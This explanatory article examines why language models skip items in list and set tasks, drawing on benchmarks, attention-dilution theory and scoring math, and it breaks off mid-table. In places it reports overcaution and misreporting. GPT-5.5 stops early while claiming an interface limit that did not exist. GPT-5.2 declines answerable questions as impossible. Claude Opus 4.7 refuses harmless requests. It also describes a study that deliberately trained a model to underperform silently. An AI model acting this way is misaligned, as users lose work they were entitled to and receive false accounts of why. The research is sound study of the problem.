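# Why language models skip items in exhaustive list and set operations

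## What counts as a skipped item, and the two explanations

People often use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for list work such as pulling every overdue invoice out of a ledger, translating each row of a table, or finding the names that appear on both of two membership rolls. Each of these tasks has one complete answer, but models often leave items out, usually without notice, and they tend to skip more as the list gets longer. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that models cannot do better in the way people use them. The other is that training taught them to do less than they could.

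Suppose a model is given a list of 100 customer messages, one per line, and told to return every message that asks for a refund, which 40 of them do. It might work down to line 100 but miss ten of the 40 at scattered points and add two messages that never mentioned a refund (the gappy answer). It might return the first 16 refund requests correctly and then end (the cut-off answer). Or it might return the first ten and write "and so on for the remaining messages" (the abbreviated answer).

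### Counting what is missing

An omission is an item that belongs in the complete answer but does not appear in the model's output. Items covered only by "and so on" are therefore omissions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same standard to score unfinished list work. Its rubric gives no credit for placeholders, the remark "same pattern", or an offer to finish later. It does give credit for terse answers and answers with a small factual slip, because it measures whether the model did the work, not how well.

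Two numbers describe a faulty list. Recall is the share of correct items that the model listed, and precision is the share of listed items that are correct. The gappy answer contains 32 messages, of which 30 are right, so its recall is 30/40 = 0.75 and its precision is 30/32 ≈ 0.94. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 30 / (32 + 40) ≈ 0.83

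The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. The cut-off answer has perfect precision and a recall of 0.40, so its F1 is 0.57, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.70.

A wrongly included message is also easier for a reader to catch than a missing one, because it is on the page to be checked. To find a missing message, the reader has to do the original task again, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*.

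### Four kinds of list task

Copying or transforming every item is in principle the simplest case. The model translates, rewrites or labels every line, so it doesn't have to judge which lines belong. It does have to keep track of its place, write an output about as long as the input, and stop right after the last line.

Filtering, as in the refund example, adds a decision for every line. That decision can be almost trivial, as when Chen and colleagues showed models 15 English words and asked for those with a double letter, or those ending in "s", which requires no knowledge of the world. Filtering is harder when the items are in running prose and the model must first recognise them, as when an engineer wants every sensor that a patent describes.

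Set operations involve two lists. Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen (2024), in *SetLexSem Challenge*, define them through membership tests:

- Union: everything that is in A or in B.
- Intersection: everything that is in A and also in B.
- Difference: everything that is in A and not in B.

The tests are simple, but there are many of them. Intersecting two lists of 100 names pair by pair takes up to 10,000 comparisons. A union of the same lists drops only duplicates, so the answer can have up to 200 names. For a difference, the model has to check that each name it keeps appears nowhere in the other list.

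Listing from memory is different because the request doesn't contain the candidate items. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) wrote 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, such as the songs by one artist that received a particular nomination. Without test-time reasoning (working text that a model writes before its answer), none of their models reached 37% F1. When they supplied the Wikipedia page that held the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and the nine models they tested this way gained between 34 and 65 points. Most of the shortfall came from knowledge the model lacked or failed to retrieve. Omissions in such lists are therefore poor evidence of how models handle items in the prompt, and tasks like the refund example are better for studying skipping.

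### How a model writes a list

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce an answer, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one. The computation then repeats with that token added to the text. The model cannot revise earlier tokens, so if it skips line 22 and writes line 24, it can add line 22 later but cannot insert it before line 24.

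At each step, the model draws on the request and its own answer so far through a mechanism called attention. Attention gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion. The amount of computation behind each new token is roughly fixed, which Akhbari and colleagues mention as one possible source of models' trouble with step-by-step procedures. Test-time reasoning loosens that constraint, since more text means more computation. In the refund task, a model could reason through the 100 messages one at a time before writing the list.

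An answer ends when the model outputs a special stop token, which it learns to predict from text like any other token. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) describes base models, which have only learned to predict the next word, returning nothing for programming prompts that ended with the mark that closes a code block. This is probably because the mark often came at the end of a document in their training text. Post-training, first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then by reward (reinforcement learning), changes when the stop token becomes probable.

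Chen and colleagues write the probability of a whole listed set as a product. For items e₁ to eₖ, and with every term also depending on the request:

P(list) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(eₖ | e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × P(stop | e₁, …, eₖ)

The last term concerns when to stop, and all the others concern what to write next. The stop term appears only once, even though the model can stop after any item, because the probability of a further item already includes the probability that the answer goes on. If a model that samples its tokens at random had a 2% chance of stopping after each refund request, fewer than half of its answers would reach the fortieth (0.98 to the power of 39 is about 0.45). A model that always takes the most probable token would instead stop at the first point where the stop token is the most probable, and it would stop in the same place each time.

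In the gappy answer, the model reached the end of the list but at several points wrote a later message in place of one that qualified, which points to a problem with choosing what to write next rather than when to stop. In the cut-off answer, the model chose every item correctly but stopped 24 items early. The abbreviated answer involves both. The model wrote "and so on", which is ordinary text, where the eleventh message should have been, and stopping is the natural continuation of that phrase. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, quotes a real instance from another user's test of a model on a puzzle with a very long solution: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". According to The Decoder's *AI response paper was just a joke*, Lawsen meant the paper as a joke and it is full of errors, so little else in it is reliable.

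The shape of an answer does not establish why items are missing. Gaps may mean the model could not list everything, but they may also come from a habit of giving a fair selection where the user wanted every item. A model may stop early to keep its answer short, or because it has lost its place and treats the last message it wrote as the end of the list.

### Capability limit and learned policy

A capability limit here means an omission the model cannot avoid under a given procedure and budget, regardless of instructions or rewards. A learned policy is a tendency to do less than the model could under the same procedure and budget, and it can come from training or instructions. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for a rule that links situations to actions, and it implies no intention. An operator's hidden instruction to keep answers brief would count as a source of such a policy.

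The case for a limit is that the model has to find 40 messages among 100 while keeping track of which ones it has listed, rejected and not yet reached, with a fixed amount of computation per token and no way to revise. Chen and Fleming (2026) argue in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* that a model listing items freely also has no criterion for when the list is complete, so it would leave items out even with unlimited room to write, and running out of room makes it omit more. This is more an argument than a measurement, and it is strongest when the items are scattered through prose, because with a numbered list the model can use the last line as its criterion.

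On the other hand, long outputs cost the developer money and take the reader longer to read, so training may well favour answers that sample a list over answers that exhaust it. Kane and colleagues showed that training can produce such a habit by creating one on purpose. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks with 8 to 14 easy items, such as sorting support tickets into categories. The example answers covered roughly 25 to 60% of the items and then stopped, some with a remark or placeholders and some without any notice. Omissions of that kind come from the examples, not from the difficulty of the items. Whether ordinary training leaves a similar habit is a separate question. It also matters for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools and sometimes skip files in a large job.

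An ordinary failure rarely shows which explanation applies. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, use "laziness" for answers that end early or meet only part of a request. They say the models may be over-optimised for conciseness or may have an inherent difficulty with several demands at once. In their tests, GPT-4o gave five of the eight items that one prompt asked for, and wrote 326 words of a 1,000-word essay. When it was also told to be exhaustive, the essay grew to 988 words, which looks like a policy of brevity rather than an inability. But the answer to the list prompt got slightly shorter under the same instruction, falling from 299 words to 269. The study used only three prompts and changed the randomness of the output between the two conditions, so it can illustrate the problem but not resolve it.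 *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the more general problem as an open question, namely how to tell a model that lacks an ability from one that has it and fails to use it.

### Ability depends on the procedure

The sharpest public argument over this distinction was about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks moves between three pegs, one disk at a time and never a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so adding a few disks makes the list of moves much longer. The same two explanations apply here, although the parallel with the refund task is loose because each move depends on the ones before it and the typical failure is a wrong move, not a missing one.

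*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, or about 100 to 200 moves, well within the length of text they could handle. The first wrong move also came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) proposes instead that the model anticipates an impractically long output and "implicitly chooses to abandon the attempt". The early errors count against this explanation, because a model that was only saving length should produce a correct beginning and then stop. But a model that reasoned too little beforehand could also go wrong at move 40, so the position of the first error does not settle which explanation is right.

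Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. They used a separate model call for each move, sampled several answers, and accepted a move once it had a set number of votes more than any other. Relatively small models without test-time reasoning were enough. This result doesn't show that the earlier failures were a matter of policy, because Meyerson and colleagues changed the procedure and used far more computation. The limit may still hold under the old procedure.

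The same holds for plain lists. On the 15-word filtering task of Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.1 reached an F1 of 0.673 when it wrote the list directly and 0.976 with test-time reasoning. Chen and Fleming asked models for all the components of a given type in a technical document, and raised average recall from 65.6% to 92.1% by merging the answers to four independent queries. Whether a model can list everything therefore depends on the procedure (one call or many, reasoning or none, which tools, what output format) and the budget of tokens and calls. An improvement that comes with a new procedure is compatible with both explanations, but one that comes from changing only the request, with the procedure and budget fixed, points to policy. A prompt such as "check every line first" may not meet that condition, because it can lead the model to write out its checks and so use more tokens.

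One cause of omissions falls between the two definitions. If hardly any example answers in post-training ran past 30 items, the model may learn that lists end at around that length, so the stop token becomes probable near item 30 whatever the input contains. This habit comes from training, as a policy does, but it need not reflect a preference for brevity, and asking for completeness may not change it. It is a failure of length generalization, the ability to perform a task correctly on inputs or outputs longer than those seen in training. How to classify it depends on what the model does past its usual stopping point. If someone blocks the stop token and the model lists items 31 to 40 correctly, it already had the ability to continue, and the habit was stopping it. If it starts to repeat itself or invent messages, the short examples also left it with a limit.

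## How often models skip items, and how this grows with the list

Few benchmarks count skipped items directly. Most record whether the whole answer was correct or how close a total was to the right number, and several use tasks that only resemble list work. Results generally get worse as the number of items grows, but marking the whole answer wrong for any error can produce much of that decline even if the model handles each item as well as before.

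### Unions and intersections of short lists

In 2024, Akhbari and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Claude Haiku, on set operations. They gave each model two sets of words or numbers, each with 2, 4, 8 or 16 members, and asked for the union, intersection, difference or symmetric difference (everything that belongs to exactly one of the two sets). There was no partial credit, so an answer that missed one member scored the same as an answer that missed them all.

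Average accuracy fell from 90.4% for sets of two members to 80.6%, 70.5% and 54.4% for sets of four, eight and sixteen. The two sets in each problem together have 4, 8, 16 or 32 members. A model that handled each member correctly 98% of the time, regardless of list length, would get the whole answer right 92%, 85%, 72% and 52% of the time. These figures match the measured ones only roughly, since the measured averages mix four operations and seven models of very different strength. Still, models could fail almost half of the largest problems even if their error rate per item were small and did not grow with the list.

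Accuracy also depended on the operation, averaging 88.9% for union, 73.0% for difference, 71.2% for intersection and 65.3% for symmetric difference. Akhbari and colleagues do not explain why intersection is harder than union, but most of the gap comes from sets of numbers, where accuracy was 90.0% for union and 57.9% for intersection. For sets of words, the figures were 87.9% and 82.9%. In one experiment with randomly chosen words, Claude Haiku did better on intersection (86.7%) than on union (80.1%).

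The most likely reason is a shortcut that works only for union. Akhbari and colleagues drew the two sets at random, so by default they overlapped only by chance. A model can therefore get the union right or nearly right by copying out both lists without comparing them. For an intersection, it has to compare them, and the correct answer often has very few members or none. If this explanation is right, many failed intersections included an item that didn't belong rather than omitting one. The published accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

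A further experiment with Claude Haiku supports the idea that false matches are part of the problem. When each set held only one kind of word, such as mammals in one and vehicles in the other, the model got 91.1% of intersections right. When the researchers swapped half the words between the sets, so that each contained both kinds, accuracy fell to 50.1%. Accuracy on unions fell only slightly, from 91.6% to 88.6%. One pair of swapped sets had "grandpa" and "nan" in one set and "gramps" and "granny" in the other. Those sets have no word in common, but a model that compares words partly by meaning could easily match them.

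### Hundreds of required words in one report

Real work often involves lists of more than sixteen items. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested longer lists with a benchmark called IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report that contained every word on a given list, such as "accountability" or "strategy". The lists ran from 10 to 500 words in steps of 10, with five runs at each length, and a program searched the report for each word. The score is the share of required words that the model included, so it is a form of recall and doesn't have the all-or-nothing problem.

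With 500 words, the best model in July 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro at 68.9% accuracy, followed by o3 at 62.8% and Grok 3 at 61.9%. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 showed threshold decay, staying nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then falling. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed linear decay, declining steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout showed exponential decay, losing most of their accuracy early and then levelling off at a low level.

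The shapes look different in numbers of words than in percentages. The table gives the average number of required words per report, with the percentage in brackets.

| Model | List of 100 | List of 250 | List of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 (98.4%) | 212 (84.8%) | 345 (68.9%) |
| o3, high effort | 98 (98.2%) | 245 (97.8%) | 314 (62.8%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 (95.4%) | 185 (74.0%) | 245 (48.9%) |
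| o4-mini, medium effort | 98 (97.8%) | 217 (86.8%) | 172 (34.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 49 (49.0%) | 56 (22.2%) | 77 (15.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43 (43.4%) | 42 (16.6%) | 43 (8.5%) |

Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 43 required words whether the list had 100 or 500. Its response time also stayed between 9 and 12 seconds, so its reports probably did not get longer. The required words came from company filings, and some would appear in almost any business report. A model that wrote the same short report every time would produce this "exponential" curve as the list grew, even if it never lost track of a word.

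o4-mini included fewer words from a list of 500 than from a list of 250, and its average response time fell from 436 seconds to 29. With o3 at high effort, response time fell from 220 seconds to 158 while the share of missing words rose from about 2% to 37%. Jaroslawicz and colleagues suggest that these models tend to avoid writing long outputs. For the 500-word list, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so including every listed word would have required roughly every third word to come from the list.

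When a model does less work as the task grows, at the same effort setting, a learned policy explains this better than a simple limit does. This is not proof, because response times also depend on the provider's servers, and a model might cut its reasoning short because it cannot organise that many words. Grok 3 also wrote reports of about that length but included 61.9% of the words, so short output alone does not explain o4-mini's 34.4%. The experiment used one prompt throughout, and a version that explicitly asked for a longer report would have given stronger evidence.

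Most of the errors were omissions. Jaroslawicz and colleagues separately counted cases where a model used a related form of a word, such as "accountable" for "accountability". GPT-4o made more of these substitutions than omissions with 50 words, but with 500 words, every model omitted 4 to 35 times as many words as it altered.

Models also favoured words near the start of the list. The researchers divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. This ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 words. For GPT-4.1 mini it was 3.4 with 100 words and 2.9 with 250. Beyond 300 words it fell towards 1 to 1.5 for most models, which the researchers interpret as a change from selective to uniform failure. Part of that fall is a mathematical consequence of high error rates. Llama 4 Scout missed 93% of the words on the longest lists, so its ratio could not have exceeded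 1.25 even if every word it got right had been in the first third.

Models may not all do better on early words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a smaller test by Li and colleagues, with 3 to 20 required words, in which GPT-4 did better on early words but Llama 3 8B did better on late ones.

Kutomanov also makes a more basic objection to IFScale. Listing 500 words would be trivial, but Jaroslawicz and colleagues rejected bare lists, refusals, and reports that a second model judged incoherent, and asked the model again. The task is hard because all the words must fit into one sensible text, and every added word makes that harder. The curves therefore reflect both how well a model keeps track of a list and how well it works many words into one text, and only the first matters to someone who wants 40 refund requests copied out.

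### A 2026 rerun on newer models

Newer models score much higher on IFScale, according to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 blog post by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents. Arize first repeated the original test on three of the older models and got similar results, within 3 percentage points of the original scores on short lists and about 10 points at 500 words. The newer models then scored 100% on the full list of 500, so Arize built a 10,000-word vocabulary to test longer lists.

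The newer models failed at very different list lengths and in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 words and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000. It also refused many requests, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of harmless words, so Arize removed suspicious words from the vocabulary and retried. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words, but above that it often used its whole output budget on reasoning and returned little or no report.

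GPT-5.5 did best, including 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. It sometimes wrote part of a report and then stopped. In one such case, with a list of 4,000 terms, it wrote that the report "cannot be produced in full within the practical response limits of this interface". The interface did not impose that limit, because the model included almost all of 5,000 words in other runs of the same test. This is one of the clearer signs in these benchmarks of a learned policy of stopping early, although it comes from a handful of runs and Arize did not investigate it further.

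The headline claim of a tenfold improvement applies only to some models, since the breaking points range from 750 words to more than 9,000. The perfect scores on the original 500 words are a like-for-like comparison and hard to attribute to chance. The higher limits are less certain because they depend on a new vocabulary and few runs. Arize made 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro across all list lengths.

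Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, independently tested models of the same generation and got results that look far worse. Eliav gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules about a single piece of writing, such as required words, forbidden words, the number of paragraphs and the exact opening text. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that satisfied all of them, regardless of the rules' format or position in the prompt.

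Eliav counted perfect answers and Arize counted individual words, so their results do not contradict each other. A model that satisfied each rule 90% of the time would satisfy all 80 only about once in 4,600 attempts. Eliav's rules also restrict one another, since a limit on length leaves less room for required words. Eliav's study does not confirm Arize's results either, and the figures for lists of thousands of words come from Arize's own runs.

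### What happens to each item as the number grows

The gap between these two studies raises the question of how much worse a model gets at each item as the number of items grows. Figures from Harada and colleagues, reported by Kutomanov, give a rough answer. Harada's team gave GPT-4o between one and ten formatting instructions at once. With one instruction, it succeeded 94% of the time. With ten, it followed each instruction 85% of the time but followed all ten in only 21% of answers. Ten independent instructions at 85% each would give 20%, so multiplication accounts for most of the drop to 21%. The fall from 94% to 85% shows that the model also handled each instruction less well.

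Vasileva tested this on a larger scale in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, using 14 models, 1 to 12 constraints per text and more than 82,000 samples, all checked by programs. Models stopped being reliable beyond five or six constraints. Failures on different constraints were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.017 between any two, where 0 means that failing one does not predict failing the other. Vasileva therefore attributes the fall in performance to single failures adding up rather than to pairs of constraints interfering with each other.

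Two of Vasileva's findings do not fit a model in which success rates simply multiply. Performance levelled off at about 16%, whereas a product of success rates below 100% would keep falling towards zero. Performance also fell 2.4 times faster on constraints about relations between parts of the text than on constraints about single words, although the relational constraints were not systematically harder on their own. Vasileva takes this as a sign of a general limit on capacity. It suggests that the number of demands affects how well a model meets each one, but the benchmark cannot show whether the model was unable to meet them or gave some of them less attention than it could have.

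A parallel test on images gave a different result. Ten models had to select things from computer-generated scenes under up to eight constraints, and their failures were strongly correlated (0.89). The scores of models that recognised the scene accurately barely fell as constraints were added, while those of weaker models fell by 17 to 28 points. The main problem in selecting items from an image was therefore recognising what was there rather than handling many conditions.

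To measure the effect of load by itself, Kutomanov designed a task in which the items cannot interfere with each other. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another, and must write out the text with all the replacements made. Each place where a rule applies counts as a separate trial, and a program determines the correct word for each place. The task avoids the problem that a coherent report becomes harder to write with every required word, and it lets researchers vary the number of rules separately from the length of the text.

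Kutomanov collected 642,430 trials from 2,958 such requests to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and estimated how the chance of a correct replacement depends on the number of rules, the place of a rule in the list, the length of the text, the position of the word, and the share of words that need replacing. Kutomanov then used those estimates to calculate an "instruction capacity", the number of rules at which the model still gets a chosen share of replacements right. At 95%, the capacity was about 37 to 38 rules, but it was only about 18 to 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

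The number of items GPT-4o mini can handle depends on the task. On IFScale, it included 94% of the words from a list of only 10, and 66% from a list of 50. Success on the replacement task fell gradually as rules were added, and the experimenter chose the 95% threshold, so someone who needs every replacement to be right would have to stay well below 37 rules. The measure also counts wrong replacements as failures, so it is not a pure omission rate.

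### Counting and collecting over long inputs

Much practical list work involves finding items spread over hundreds of pages. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, tested this with a benchmark called RIKER. Roig created a database of invented landlords, tenants and employees, then generated leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it, so the correct answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions, such as "What is the monthly rent?", need only one document. What Roig calls aggregation questions need many, for example to count a landlord's leases or list all of the landlord's tenants.

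In RIKER, all the questions for a given input length use the same documents, so the results can show whether a model has trouble with long inputs in general or with collecting items from them. The strongest models mostly have trouble with collecting. Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy on single-document questions fell from 91.4% with 32,000 tokens of documents to 88.8% with 200,000, while its accuracy on aggregation questions fell from 92.6% to 59.6%. Llama 3.1 405B, tested up to 128,000 tokens, fell from 79.1% to 69.9% on single-document questions and from 70.5% to 26.6% on aggregation questions.

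The benchmark's aggregation scores combine questions that ask for a list with questions about sums, comparisons and dates, though, so they do not show how often models skip items. At 200,000 tokens, 13.3% of Qwen3-Next-80B's aggregation answers also failed in a different way, running on until they hit the maximum output length, which Roig interprets as a sign of endless repetition.

RIKER also raises the number of items and the length of the input together, from 110 documents at 32,000 tokens to 637 at 200,000. A study by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov summarises, separated the two. Models read a stream of updates to a set of named values and then had to give the latest value of each. With the length of the text held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to track two values but got fewer than 5% right with 46. So adding items can sharply reduce accuracy even when the input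 does not get longer, at least when the input also contains outdated values.

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *OOLONG*, looked more closely at which step of an aggregation task goes wrong. One half of their benchmark fills the input with short texts that are easy to classify, such as text messages that are or are not spam, and asks about the whole collection. A question might be how many messages are spam, or which user sent the most. The answer is a number, a label, a date or a user, never a list. Scores fell steeply with length:

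| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

The main problem seems to have been finding the relevant texts and keeping count, rather than classifying each text. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to every text, so that the model only had to find and count them, the four models they tried improved by between 0.8 and 10.9 points. The gain was no greater on long inputs, as it should have been if small classification mistakes were accumulating.

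The scoring of numerical answers also exaggerates the effect of length. A count that is off by one scores 0.75, and each further unit of error multiplies the score by 0.75. A model that overlooks 1% of the relevant messages would be off by one if there were 100 of them, and score 0.75. With 2,000 relevant messages, the same omission rate would put it off by 20, and it would score about 0.003.

Many of the lowest scores were partly due to models not attempting questions. With 256,000 tokens of input, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2, the newer model, attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. In the other cases, it described the task as impossible or impractical. Bertsch and colleagues think that GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if it had attempted more questions. Its low score at least partly reflects how readily it declines, although the questions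 it skipped may have been harder. Eliav found something similar in a test of simple recall, where refusals rose from zero to between 79% and 90% as the input approached a model's maximum length.

Other models failed because they tried to check every item. DeepSeek-R1 tended to label every text in its reasoning before identifying the relevant ones, and it never reached an answer in 56.3% of the reasoning traces that Bertsch and colleagues examined. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of output tokens on 64% of the questions at 256,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro on 45%. For these models, checking every item exceeded the output budget, which is a capability limit in the sense used here. A larger budget or a separate call for each batch of texts might remove it.

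More reasoning did not reliably help either. Raising GPT-5-nano's reasoning effort from low to high improved its results only on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the extra effort leads the model to list a label for every text on shorter inputs, but that longer inputs leave no room for this.

### Totals that hide missing items, and answers that are sets

A benchmark that asks for a count can also make a system look more complete than it is. For *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 362 questions about a collection of research papers, such as how many datasets researchers use for a certain purpose. The sets to be counted had up to 29 members. Zhu and colleagues measured both the error in the total and the share of relevant passages that each system kept for the model to read.

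For GPT-4o mini, the error in the total was a poor measure of how many relevant passages were missed. A standard retrieval system, which searches for the passages most similar to the question and passes a fixed number of them to the model, kept 0.8% of the relevant passages, yet its totals were off by only 2.3 on average. A system that Zhu and colleagues designed to search more thoroughly kept 21% but was off by 3.2. With no documents at all, the model was off by 3.7. Most of the correct totals were small, so guessing a small number produced a small error.

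The low coverage also shows that an item can be lost before the language model starts its list. If a search returns ten passages and the answer is spread over 20, the model can't recover the rest by writing the list more carefully. Systems that search in several rounds had the same problem, and Zhu and colleagues describe one that stopped as soon as it had found part of the evidence. Their recall figures therefore apply to the search, and a model with the whole collection in its prompt could do much better or fail for other reasons.

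GraphWalks is more relevant here because the correct answer is a set. The prompt describes a network of linked points, and in the breadth-first version the model must return the points reachable from a starting point in a given number of steps. On inputs below 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k* lists GPT-5.2 as the leader with 94.0%. On longer inputs, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. For inputs of a million tokens, the wiki jc-aiwiki lists 79.4% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

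Those scores are second-hand and cover different length ranges, so comparisons between the lists are only approximate. The scores still suggest that by mid-2026 the best models could return most of such a set from an extremely long input. It is harder to tell why they did not return all of it, because a single percentage does not distinguish omitted points from wrongly added ones. Unlike a plain list, the task also builds each step on the points found in the step before. A model that overlooks one early link may therefore miss every point reached through it, so that one mistake looks like many omissions.

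## Attention spread over many items, and items that are absent

To copy an item from the prompt, a model has to find it through attention, whose weights add up to one. As a list grows, this total is spread over more items, so each tends to get less. This attention dilution could explain why omissions increase with list length. An item's position in the input and its similarity to other items also affect whether the model finds it. Set differences add another difficulty because the model has to detect that an item is absent.

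### How one item's share shrinks

Attention works through many parallel units called heads. A head gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches what the head is looking for. A function called softmax then turns the scores z₁ to zₙ into weights:

weight of token i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose that each item is a single token, and that the item the head is looking for scores higher than each of the n − 1 others by a gap g. If the others all have the same score, it cancels out and leaves

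weight = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With a gap of 5, e^g is about 148. The right item receives a weight of 0.91 among 16 items, 0.60 among 100 and 0.13 among 1,000. It has the highest score in all three cases, but with 1,000 items, 87% of the weight falls on the wrong ones.

Solving the formula for g gives the gap that would hold the weight at a chosen level w:

g = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

An attention weight of 0.9 on one item needs a score gap of 4.9 for 16 items, 6.8 for 100 and 9.1 for 1,000. Every tenfold increase in the list adds about 2.3, so the gap has to grow like ln n. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) also state this in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. This growth is slow, but if a model's gap is fixed, the weight will eventually drop below 0.9 as the list gets longer.

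Real items consist of several tokens. If the 100 customer messages in the refund example had 30 tokens each, attention would be divided among 3,000 tokens. But most of them would score far below the best match and add little to the total.

The refund task also has 40 correct items. If an attention head scored all 40 equally, none could receive more than 1/40 of the weight, however much lower the other 60 scored, so no single head could read all 40 clearly at once. A model that writes the list in order doesn't need to read them all at once, because at each step it only has to find the next refund request after the last one it copied. Dilution should therefore harm copying a list in order less than answering questions about the whole list, such as how many messages ask for a refund.

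Spreading attention over many items cannot fully explain the skipping, because models also fail on lists of 15 words, where a modest gap between one item's attention score and the others' is enough to keep attention on that item.

### The dispersion theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution eventually affects every head that reads the whole input, under four assumptions:

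- The tokens come from a finite vocabulary.
- Every layer is either a continuous function applied to each token separately or a softmax attention layer.
- The softmax temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax, is above zero.
- The head attends to all the items, not just nearby ones.

The proof first assumes that all the scores lie within a fixed range of width δ. A token gets the most weight when it has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest. Even then, at temperature 1, its weight is at most e^δ / n, which falls towards zero as the number of tokens, n, grows. The proof then shows that such a range exists. A finite vocabulary puts the starting values in a bounded region, continuous functions keep them bounded, and attention only takes weighted averages, which cannot leave the region. The scores therefore have limits that do not depend on the length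 of the input, so for any small weight ε, there is a length beyond which no token receives more than ε.

How soon this matters depends on the spread of the scores. Veličković and colleagues measured it on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, a small open model, the average spread was 5.7. With that spread, no token in the file could receive more than about 7% of the weight. A head with the widest spread they found in the model, 14.8, could in principle keep over 90% of its weight on one token among 100,000, if all the others had the lowest score.

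The theorem therefore guarantees failure at some length, but we can infer little from it about a list of 100 messages. At realistic lengths, a model can avoid dilution in several ways. If it has many heads, one that stays sharp may be enough, and in heads that read only nearby text, few tokens compete for attention however long the input is.

Having multiple layers also helps. An early layer can determine whether a message asks for a refund while attending only to that message, and store the result at one of the message's tokens. A later head then has to pick out stored results instead of searching all the text. Researchers have found "filter heads" that seem to do something similar. Residual connections, which carry each token's information past the attention layers, preserve these results even when attention is spread out.

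To show dilution in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to report the class of the highest-valued item in a set. The training sets had at most 16 items each. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

Dilution probably explains only part of this fall. The values were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average difference between the highest and the second highest shrinks from about 0.06 with 16 items to 0.00006 with 16,384. The head therefore had to distinguish closer values as well as choose among more items. Lowering the temperature to sharpen its attention, which helps little when the wrong item has the highest score, raised accuracy with 1,024 items only to 57.7%.

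### Measuring dilution and repairing it

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured attention dilution in BlockSearch, a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that they trained to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or roughly a million tokens.

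For comparison, they trained a conventional search model from the same base. It turns each document into a vector separately and ranks the documents by similarity to the query, so it never splits attention across documents. The table gives results for MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. The second column is the share of one layer's attention output that came from the right document, and the others show how often each system ranked that document first.

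| Documents | Right document's share | BlockSearch | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|
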